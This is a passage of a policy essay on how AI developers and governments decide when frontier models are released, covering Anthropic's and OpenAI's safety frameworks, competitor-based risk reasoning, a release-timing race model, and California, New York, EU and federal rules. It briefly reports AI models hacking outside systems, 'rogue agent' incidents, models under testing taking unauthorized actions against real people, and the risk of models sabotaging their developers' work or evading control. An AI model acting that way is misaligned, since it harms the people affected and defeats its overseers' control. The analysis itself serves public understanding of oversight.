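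OpenAI's handling of the Critical level shows how much depends on interpretation. In April 2025, it wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. When it judged in August 2026 that Astra might have reached it, OpenAI had not published that update, and the existing version described detailed safeguards only for High. OpenAI introduced stricter controls and paused only the activities involving Astra that did not meet them. OpenAI itself decides whether those controls amounted to a Critical standard, and therefore whether it satisfied the instruction to halt.

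Supporters of thresholds can reply that outsiders know about most of these problems because the companies put their rules in writing. Without published standards, nobody could have noticed that Anthropic narrowed its standard or that OpenAI missed its own deadline for an update. An employee who thinks a launch is premature can also point to a specific commitment, which is easier than arguing from general unease. These advantages are real, but they make a broken promise more embarrassing without preventing it, and a company under enough pressure may accept that.

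OpenAI has also proposed shared thresholds, under which each of several developers would have to show that its safeguards are adequate before going further. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the proposal leaves open where to set the first threshold and how a company would pass the check. Shared rules would make it harder for one company to quietly relax a standard, but they would not clarify a standard that is vague.

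### When a developer cannot rule a danger out

The best answer to uncertain tests is to shift the burden of proof. A simple threshold rule applies safeguards once the evidence shows that a model has the dangerous ability, while the "cannot rule out" standard applies them unless the evidence shows that it doesn't. Anthropic used the "cannot rule out" standard for Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI used it for Astra in August 2026. OpenAI began tightening its controls before it had finished measuring the model, and confirmed the Critical rating only in September.

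The argument for this standard is that one possible mistake is much worse than the other. A company that adds unnecessary safeguards loses some money and time, and its model refuses some legitimate requests, but if it omits necessary safeguards, people may die. Suppose the second mistake would do 100 times as much harm as adding the safeguards. Then adding them is worthwhile if there is more than about a 1% chance that the model is dangerous, assuming they work. A company that waits for proof of danger is in effect requiring a much higher probability.

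A company can also adopt part of the standard. Anthropic had decided that Claude Opus 4.6 was below the threshold for automating AI research, but it still published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, similar to what the policy would have required above the threshold. This took some extra analysis but avoided a long argument over an unclear test result.

The standard will become less useful as models improve, because a developer will rarely be able to rule out dangerous capabilities. Every new model will then need the safeguards, so the threshold will no longer distinguish between models, and the release decision will depend almost entirely on whether the safeguards work. This may be acceptable for biological misuse, since a company can keep the same filters and improve them with each release.

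A threshold that applies whenever a developer cannot rule out a danger is much harder to follow where no adequate safeguard exists yet. Anthropic had spent months preparing its ASL-3 protections, so applying them to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution caused fairly little disruption. If the next threshold required a company to stop training for a year, acting on the same uncertainty would be far more disruptive, and its staff would have a much stronger incentive to decide that they could rule the danger out.

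## The case for measuring risk against competitors

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause whenever its safeguards fell behind its models. Its new argument considers the combined risk from all developers, since that is the risk the public faces. Anthropic argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others carried on without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. A careful company's pause could therefore increase the total risk. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, who told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors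 are blazing ahead."

Whether Anthropic is right depends on how much good a careful developer does by staying in the race. Suppose the developer's own models add one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe, while rivals copy enough of its safety research to lower their combined risk by two points. If the developer leaves and its research stops, the total risk rises by one point. But a strong competitor also makes its rivals hurry. If that pressure adds more than one point to the rivals' risk, the world is safer if the developer leaves.

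There is some evidence that a careful developer influences its rivals. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy, and Anthropic reports that some companies have also introduced filters like its own against biological weapons. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls this strategy the "Race to the Top." In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then almost always take more interest in it. But he admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead "also accelerates the field."

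In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic's racing causes other developers to race too, and that the company could still influence them from second place. If so, a pause of a few months would reduce Anthropic's influence but not eliminate it.

Anthropic also had practical reasons for the change. It expected the safeguards for more dangerous future models to be very hard for one company to build. For example, the research organization RAND has described a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers, and considers it "currently not possible" to meet. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the AI governance research organization GovAI, points out that the old policy also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since the admission could trigger costly safeguards or a pause.

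### What replaced the promise to pause

Anthropic's old promise had always allowed exceptions. In 2023, the company reserved the right to loosen its restrictions in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version of the policy made the exceptions much broader, saying that Anthropic might lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of the policy's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections.

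In Williams and Freund's account, Anthropic used to start from strong future safeguards that it could lower if rivals didn't match them. Since the rewrite, it starts from weaker ones, which it will strengthen if rivals strengthen theirs or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic still promises to maintain at least its ASL-3 safeguards for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons. But for more capable models, it now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry.

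For a model that could replace the rare experts needed to invent a new biological weapon, Anthropic plans to extend its existing protections to more kinds of request and to advise policymakers on detecting the most worrying threats. It recommends a much stricter standard for the industry, under which developers would have to make a strong argument that even well-funded groups would not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Making that argument would probably require security against theft by states. Anthropic will work toward this standard but won't promise to meet it alone.

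Anthropic replaced the pause commitment with the risk reports described earlier and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals against which it grades its own progress. One goal was to build an internal method that could find ways around its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it paid to look for them. The target date was January 1, 2027, and Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met it on October 6, 2026. The Roadmap can produce useful work, but its goals are not hard commitments, so missing one would embarrass Anthropic without stopping a release.

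### How the current policy weighs competitors

Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on July 8, 2026, and was still current when Anthropic updated its policy page on December 2. It requires the company to estimate the absolute risk that remains from each type of threat after safeguards, then make a "risk-benefit determination" explaining whether the benefits of its models justify the risks and, if so, why. A large enough benefit can now justify going ahead with a model that lacks adequate safeguards, whereas the old policy made such a model wait however useful it was.

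Anthropic can also argue that its models add little to the risk that other companies' models already pose. If it relies even partly on this argument while the industry's absolute risk is high, its risk report must cover four further matters:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of competitors;
- how that comparison affected its assessment;
- what benefits, if any, come from keeping its models available or building stronger ones;
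- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve the report only if the argument plays "a major role" in the decision, and Anthropic doesn't define that phrase. The Responsible Scaling Officer, who interprets the policy, is also one of the two executives who could otherwise approve the report without the board. The report is periodic and covers many models, so its approval may not coincide with any particular launch.

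An appendix describes three situations in which competitors' conduct changes Anthropic's obligations. Two of them concern "highly capable" models, which could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost or have plausibly helped to double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's obligation | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a highly capable model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk | Yes, until it can make that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
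| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model, or close to one, can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk | Match or exceed those competitors' protection for its own highly capable models | Yes, until it does |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

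These obligations don't cover the case that prompted the rewrite. Suppose a rival with weak safeguards is one month behind Anthropic. Anthropic then has no clear lead, and not every competitor is careful, so neither obligation to delay applies. The obligations also don't apply to a model that could help with biological weapons but isn't "highly capable."

Anthropic adds that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases the appendix doesn't cover. In April 2026, it clarified that it remained free to pause in any circumstances it thought appropriate, though this doesn't require it to.

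### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI's April 2025 framework resembles Anthropic's old policy more than its new one. Its standard is normally absolute, but if another developer builds or releases a model at the High or Critical level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements for that type of capability. It may do so only if it has rigorously confirmed what the rival did and judges that the change won't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information that supports this claim.

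The public acknowledgment makes it harder for OpenAI to weaken its safeguards quietly. But the requirement to remain more protective than the rival is weak when the rival is very careless. Suppose OpenAI blocks 99% of dangerous requests and a competitor blocks 50%. OpenAI could drop to 60% and still be ahead, so the public would depend on the company's judgment that the overall risk had not meaningfully increased. If other developers had the same exception, each could cite the same careless rival and end up only slightly more protective than it.

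### How small risks add up

Suppose five developers each add one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe. Each can call its share small beside the four points that come from the others, and each goes ahead. Together they add five points. (If the risks are independent, the exact chance of at least one catastrophe is 4.9%.)

It is a mistake to treat a risk as small because other developers are running bigger ones. If a catastrophe would kill ten million people, adding one percentage point to its probability adds 100,000 expected deaths, whether other developers add four points or none. Anthropic's definition of marginal risk refers to the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems." The five companies could avoid all of those risks by acting together, even if no one company could avoid them alone.

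Marginal reasoning is sounder when models are substitutes. If an attacker can get the same help with a weapon from any of the five models, the fifth adds almost nothing, and its developer can truthfully say that withdrawing it would make little difference. The other four developers can say the same, so each model's marginal risk is close to zero even if the total is still five points, and only joint action would reduce that total. But if a misaligned model sabotages its own developer's work, the danger it adds doesn't disappear just because a competitor's model might do the same.

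Anthropic partly guards against this error by promising to acknowledge when its models pose significant absolute risks, even if their marginal contribution is small. If every developer did so, outsiders could estimate the total risk. But when the policy appeared, Williams and Freund found that no other frontier developer explained its decisions to proceed in a similarly structured way.

### A model of the release race

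Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the developers' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. The basic version leaves out timing, the main question in a release decision. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (Qi, 2026) analyzes a race in which each company chooses when to release.

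Two identical firms start work at the same time. A model's quality rises the longer a firm works on it, but ever more slowly, and the harm it does to society falls as quality rises. The firm that releases first gets a fixed share of the market, more than half, and the other gets the rest. If they release together, they split it equally. A firm that releases at time *t* earns

profit = e^(−*rt*) × (value of the model at time *t*) × (market share)

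where *r* is the discount rate, which makes later profits worth less. The harm to society doesn't appear in the formula because the firms don't pay for it.

A firm without a rival releases its model once the model's value is growing no faster than the discount rate. If two rivals both planned to release on that date, either could release a day earlier and capture the larger market share with almost no loss of quality. The other would then want to release a day before that, and the dates would keep getting earlier until the model was so poor that a firm would earn just as much by letting its rival go first and releasing a better model later.

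The effect can be large, as illustrative numbers in Qi's example functions show. Let quality be 1 − e^(−*t*), with *t* in years, let value equal quality, and let harm be (1 − quality)². The discount rate is 10% a year, and the first firm to release gets 60% of the market. A firm with no competitors would release after about 29 months, at 91% of the highest possible quality. In the race, the first release comes in less than nine months, at 51%, and does nearly 30 times as much harm. If the first firm gets 75% of the market, the release comes in less than four months.

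Qi's main result is that competition leads firms to release earlier than is best for society, and that the gap grows with the advantage of being first. A firm without a rival also releases too early because it ignores the harm, but in this example only by about three months if society weighs harm and value equally.

Qi has both firms releasing on the same early date, which looks wrong because a firm that tied would get only half the market. With the numbers above, it would earn a sixth less than if it let its rival go first and released at 29 months. More plausibly, one firm releases early and the other waits, though the first release still comes far too soon.

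The model also gives a reason to think that restraint by one company can help. Suppose one of the two firms promises to wait 29 months whatever happens, and its rival believes the promise. The rival then no longer fears losing the lead, and its most profitable choice is to release just before the wait ends. This would delay the first release by about 20 months, and the firm that made the promise would earn as much as it would have in the race. The result holds only with two firms, because with three, the other two would still race each other. Anthropic has several close competitors, so its worry remains reasonable.

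Qi also assumes that time makes a model safer. Frontier models often gain dangerous abilities as they improve, so extra time reduces the harm only if the developer spends enough of it on safeguards.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

Many people had understood the old policy as a firm commitment to stop. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke a promise people had relied on, and so made future cooperation between companies and governments harder. He quotes Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic employee, who had rebuked a critic of the original policy and insisted that its conditions for pausing were "very clear." Another critic, Oliver Habryka, says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy would bind the company even if it later wanted to back out.

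Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. But Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, accepts that people could easily think the policy was a binding promise, and that "Anthropic is responsible for that." Drake Thomas, another employee, said that Anthropic's text and its employees' statements in 2023 and 2024 made the commitments sound much more ironclad than they were. He said this showed poor judgment and deserved criticism. Kaplan denied that the company was making a U-turn.

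Both sides have a point, because a company can be right to abandon a promise and still deserve less trust afterward. Mowshowitz himself thinks Anthropic did better to announce the change early than to break the old rule quietly just before a release. Williams and Freund agree, and became more positive about the new policy as they studied it. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause. Anthropic can also revise the new policy's obligations to delay, which matters to anyone relying on them.

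### An excuse open to everyone

Mowshowitz also fears that pointing at worse competitors will become "a basically universal excuse" to go ahead whenever stopping would be expensive. Kaplan answers that Anthropic is committed to doing as well as its competitors or better if all of them are transparently doing the right thing about catastrophic risk. His answer doesn't address the harder case, in which some competitors are not doing so.

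Anthropic's other answer is that if it goes ahead despite a high risk, it has to say so publicly and explain why, which should alert the public and governments. Williams and Freund doubt that a report would have the same effect as a pause. A company that stops selling a valuable product gives up revenue, which is much stronger evidence that it believes the danger is real than publishing a warning and continuing to sell. Chris Painter of the testing nonprofit METR liked the emphasis on public reporting but worried about "frog-boiling," in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm.

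Comparing risk with competitors also requires facts that are hard to obtain. A developer can use a rival's public model and read its system card, but it can't readily inspect the rival's internal monitoring or the security of its weights. It knows even less about unreleased models. Anthropic admits it will often lack the information to tell whether one of its three situations applies, and says it will use its best judgment.

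This uncertainty tends to favor release. Anthropic must delay only when it has clear evidence of its own lead or strong evidence of its competitors' safety, so when it knows too little, it need not delay. That reverses the "cannot rule out" standard, under which uncertainty leads to more caution. OpenAI's exception handles uncertainty better, because OpenAI must confirm a rival's conduct before it lowers its own requirements.

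Anthropic hopes that its conditional promises will encourage rivals to show publicly that their safeguards work. Qi finds that voluntary commitments can hold a race back if each firm can observe the other's commitment and detect a breach, which lends this hope some support. In June 2026, Anthropic said it would help develop ways to verify a slowdown and expected to join one if other leading developers verifiably slowed down, according to the Daily Caller News Foundation.

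### Pausing alone in practice

Anthropic has since slowed down twice without waiting for an agreement. It paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July 2026, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). In November, it delayed pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, until January. It wanted the time mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling the delay "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

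Investors did not seem to mind the pause, as Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened after the announcement (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*). The company was also moving more than 100 employees from the teams that build its models to safety and security work, which would be a large commitment if the pause were only for show. Still, one reader of StanislavKrym's post wondered whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would use its computers for later stages of training during the pause, which outsiders can't easily check.

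The delay came before training began, so it was probably an easier decision than holding back a finished model that customers were waiting for. Even so, it suggests that a leading developer can pause on its own for weeks without losing its place. The argument about careless rivals is much stronger against a year-long pause, during which several competitors could overtake the developer.

The argument suggests that longer pauses need more than voluntary policies. Williams and Freund reason that if competition prevents developers from being careful alone, Anthropic should push harder for rules that bind all of them. In February, Karnofsky wrote that sufficient regulation did not look likely. By November, Amodei was proposing legislation for every frontier developer, including mandatory risk assessments, outside audits and limits on the pace of development.

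## The case for outside control over releases

Amodei's proposals would move part of the release decision outside the company. Drug makers run their own trials, but a regulator decides whether the medicine goes on sale. The argument for treating AI models the same way is that the developer collects the revenue from an early release while other people bear most of the risk. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) cites a Reuters report that Anthropic's leaked prospectus warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." Investors can decline to buy the shares, but the rest of the public has no comparable choice.

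Outside control could also help when a company's staff disagree. Basu recounts a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that account is right, an outside body that heard the employees' warnings and had the power to act on them could have intervened without knowing more than the employees did.

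Opponents doubt that a government could judge a model better than the people who built it. In June 2026, officials negotiated with Anthropic over two models that the government had forced offline. Anthropic co-founder Tom Brown went line by line with government specialists through how the models behave under stress, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). Officials who need a developer to explain the evidence will find it hard to overrule that developer. Aviation had a similar problem when the US regulator delegated much of the certification of the Boeing 737 MAX to Boeing's own employees, before the crashes of 2018 and 2019.

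Outside testing can also cause harm. In July, Britain's government-run AI Security Institute gave Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol internet access and turned off key safeguards to test their cyber abilities. The models took 19 unauthorized actions against real people and organizations, Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*.

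Approval also takes time, and officials have reasons to take too long. The public blames a regulator for approving a product that causes a disaster, but hardly anyone notices when a treatment arrives six months late. Because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, even a one-month review could use up much of a company's lead. David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, argued that restricting access to the best American models would undercut the country's strategy for winning the AI race, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026).

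Whether a rule favors foreign developers depends on which companies it covers. A review required only of American developers slows them but not their foreign competitors, while a law covering every model sold in a market applies to both.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and explain any material change within 30 days. By the time they release a new model, they must publish a report that summarizes their assessment of catastrophic risk and the role of outside evaluators in it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives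 are in imminent danger.

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
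- carrying out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

SB 53 gives no official the power to block a release, but it gives a company's own promises some legal force. If a company commits in its framework to hold back a model until certain safeguards are ready and then releases it without them, California's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 averaged about $1 million every eight minutes. A company can also avoid the penalty by changing the commitment before the release, as long as it publishes the change and its reasons.

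New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's definition and duties, but developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours and can face penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. The act also creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that would have prohibited developers from releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed this ban. California's legislature passed a similar ban in 2024 as part of SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill.

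### The European Union

The EU AI Act defines systemic risk much more broadly. Its definition covers risks that are specific to the most capable general-purpose models, have a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through products built on those models. The impact can come from a model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's figure, is capable enough to pose such risks. The model's developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce the risks, secure the model and report serious incidents.

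A Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out one way to meet these duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, a developer must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offense; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. It decides in advance how much risk is acceptable and may go ahead only if the model stays within that limit. It must also use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer can't find qualified evaluators.

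The developer also sends the Commission's AI Office a report on the model by the time of release, or in some cases up to 15 working days later. The office doesn't have to approve the report before the model is released, so the developer still makes the initial decision to release it. But since August 2026, the Commission has been able to order a developer to reduce a risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

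A company with yearly revenue of $68 billion, four times Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, could be fined at most about $2 billion. By the rough estimate given earlier, a week's delay would have cost Anthropic at most about a fifth of that. A company that thought such a fine likely would have a good financial reason to wait.

### OpenAI's answer to the two definitions

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework alone would not cover everything in these laws. An attack that killed 200 people would fall far short of the framework's threshold for severe harm but could count as a catastrophe under California law. The framework also leaves out harmful manipulation, which the EU Code requires signatories to assess.

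The Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI published on May 28, fills both gaps by adopting California's lower threshold and covering the Code's four risks. Its other subjects include model reporting, security, incident response and outside expert input (OpenAI, 2026).

OpenAI also said that the Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach and includes internal practices that go beyond current law. California may find it harder to enforce a stricter promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework, because SB 53 requires a developer to follow the framework it publishes to comply with the act.

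### Federal review in the United States

The US federal government reviews models mainly by agreement with their developers. In May 2026, the Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). The White House's June 2 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), directed agencies to design a broader voluntary framework.

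Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of cyber ability to decide whether a model is a "covered frontier model." The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The lobbying firm BGR reports in *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) that an earlier draft had a 90-day window. The order does not, by its own terms, authorize mandatory licensing or preclearance.

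In June, the US government restricted two companies' models. Mid-month, it sent Anthropic an export control directive, and Anthropic disabled its newest and most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the US government had asked an American company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI started with roughly 20 approved customers, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers*.

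A White House official told CNBC that the government does not approve releases and that companies participate voluntarily, according to The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI*. That may be formally correct, but an American authority has shown that it can stop or narrow a release, and there is no published standard for when it should.

Officials completed the voluntary framework in August and briefed selected companies on it, but did not publish it. According to sources quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either term. It would also limit employees' access to a model during the 30-day review. Without that limit, a company can use a dangerous model internally for months before any outsider looks at it.

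The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download. Nolan points out that these include the Chinese models that most worry US officials, from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot AI. The review could therefore delay a cooperative American company but not its foreign rivals, much as opponents of regulation fear. Some American developers of open models also dislike the exclusion, because customers might prefer closed models that appear to have government approval.

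Critics with different politics object to the secrecy of the White House framework for testing AI models. In its *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that wants enforceable federal rules, asked Trump to publish the framework. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the arrangement a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime." Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsors the FRONTIER Act, wants a civilian agency to do the testing where the public can question it. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

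Keeping the hacking tests secret is reasonable, since developers could otherwise train their models to pass them. It is much harder to justify hiding which models need review and what happens if one does badly.

### The White House Accord and its auditors

On September 29, Trump and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes much of the text. Each company promised four layers of control:

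- internal controls that monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and deployment, and that keep it from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work and makes sure that the company fixes any faults;
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls work;
- an independent committee of the board that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

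Trump called the accord morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements (Mascellino, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, 2026). According to its text, it may make sense to turn the promises into law over time. Amodei called the accord only "a start." Londono of the libertarian Cato Institute was more favorable. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (2026), he called the accord's path toward self-regulation a positive step in many ways.

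On December 3, the companies agreed on deadlines with a federal task force. By December 31, each must form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for the controls. By January 31, 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls. The companies "will aim" to have the board committee review compliance by the same date, according to a White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could therefore meet every deadline and still launch a model in February that no auditor had examined.

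The auditor also has a narrow task, which is to check whether a safeguard works as the company intended. If a company designs a filter to stop 90% of dangerous requests, an auditor could truthfully confirm that it does, even though nobody outside the company has decided whether 90% is enough.

The company also hires the auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to avoid offending it. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Desai runs a firm that sells such audits and has an interest in the answer, but the question is a good one. After accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, Congress created a board in 2002 to inspect the auditors of public companies. The accord sets up nothing comparable for AI auditors.

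Companies have a mixed record on an earlier set of promises. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored 16 companies on eight commitments from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the overall average was a little over half, and the average for securing model weights was 17%. The scores depend on what companies disclosed, so a company may have done more than its score suggests, but outsiders can't rely on undisclosed work.

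### Agreements to slow down together

An agreement among developers could answer the objection that a careful company would just fall behind its competitors. On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier." They asked the US government to back international work on the technology and rules that would make it possible to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development," The Next Web reported in *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*.

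The first 1,134 signatories included Amodei, Kaplan and Jack Clark of Anthropic. Of these, 867 gave their names and 267 signed anonymously, according to a copy of the list saved that day, akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). By early August the total had reached 1,324, according to Willison (2026), including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording.

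The signatories ask only for the means to slow down if that becomes necessary. They don't call for a slowdown now or set a condition that would trigger one, and their statement doesn't bind any company. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thinks this restraint helped the statement attract so many signatures.

Danny Sawyer of Google, one of the signatories, considered deliberate pacing extremely difficult and possibly more harmful than helpful, but signed because he thought a planned approach would be better than panic in a crisis. John Schulman, another signatory, wanted the companies to design the mechanisms voluntarily before the government stepped in, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

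Alex Bores of New York, Scott Wiener of California and Daniel Didech of Illinois, the lead lawmakers behind their states' frontier AI safety laws, wrote to the developers to call for an immediate "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" (New York State Assembly, 2026). The companies would negotiate it jointly and third parties would verify it, according to a California Senate press release. It would not replace legislation. Competition law often forbids rivals to agree to hold back products, so the companies might need the government's permission to slow down together.

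They would also need a way to measure how fast models are improving. Computing power is the easiest to measure, but Kaplan argued in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which Anthropic published on December 4, that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in abilities. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. A limit on computing power might therefore slow progress less than its designers expected, although Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Comparing abilities directly would avoid this problem, but the tests quickly stop being useful, and a company that wanted to continue development would have a reason to submit weak results.

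Kaplan's figures also point to a possible gap in California's SB 53. If his totals count computing the way SB 53 does, most of those Claude models are not "frontier models" under the act, and it does not require Anthropic to publish a report when it releases them.

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, describes pacing in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* as developers giving themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, by choice or because they have to. She argues that this need not mean a fixed delay. On her view, pacing depends on who sets the standards and who can hold a company to them.

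### Before the release or after it

Governments can require disclosure, audits or a license, or they can make developers pay for harm. Each measure can be judged by whether it changes the developer's decision before release or only raises the developer's costs afterward.

| Measure | Closest existing example | Can it stop a release beforehand? |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | SB 53's report on each new model | No, though having to publish its reasons may make a company more careful |
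| Audit | The White House Accord | Only if the audit must finish first and a bad result blocks the launch |
| Liability | Lawsuits over harm to chatbot users | No, but the expected cost may persuade a company to wait |
| Licensing | The federal restrictions of June 2026, in effect | Yes |

Disclosure takes little effort and helps the other three measures work, because auditors, courts and regulators all need a record of what the company knew. By itself, it mostly affects companies that care about their reputation. An audit could do more if the accord included a promise not to launch a model until the auditor has reported and the board committee has dealt with the findings.

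Liability affects the decision if the company expects to pay. A 1% chance of a $50 billion judgment has an expected cost of $500 million, slightly more than the most a week's delay would have cost Anthropic. If a week's work would remove the danger, waiting makes financial sense. This reasoning fails for the largest catastrophes, because a company can't pay more than it owns and the damage could be many times that. It also fails where victims can't prove that the model caused the harm.

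Only licensing reliably gives the release decision to someone other than the developer, but the objections about expertise, delay and foreign rivals also apply most strongly to it. A narrow version would reduce those problems. A regulator could review only models with the most dangerous biological or cyber abilities, under published criteria, and the developer could release the model after 30 days unless the regulator gave written reasons not to. The regulator would still need enough staff who could evaluate a frontier model without relying on its developer.

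## GPT-4o: testers' doubts against launch dates and user ratings

OpenAI launched GPT-4o, a model that accepts text, images and sound, on May 13, 2024, and it was ChatGPT's default until August 2025. No regulator had to approve the model, so anyone with doubts about it had to persuade OpenAI. The company had to weigh safety concerns against other pressures at launch, when it updated the model in April 2025, and when users demanded the model back that August.

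### The launch of May 2024

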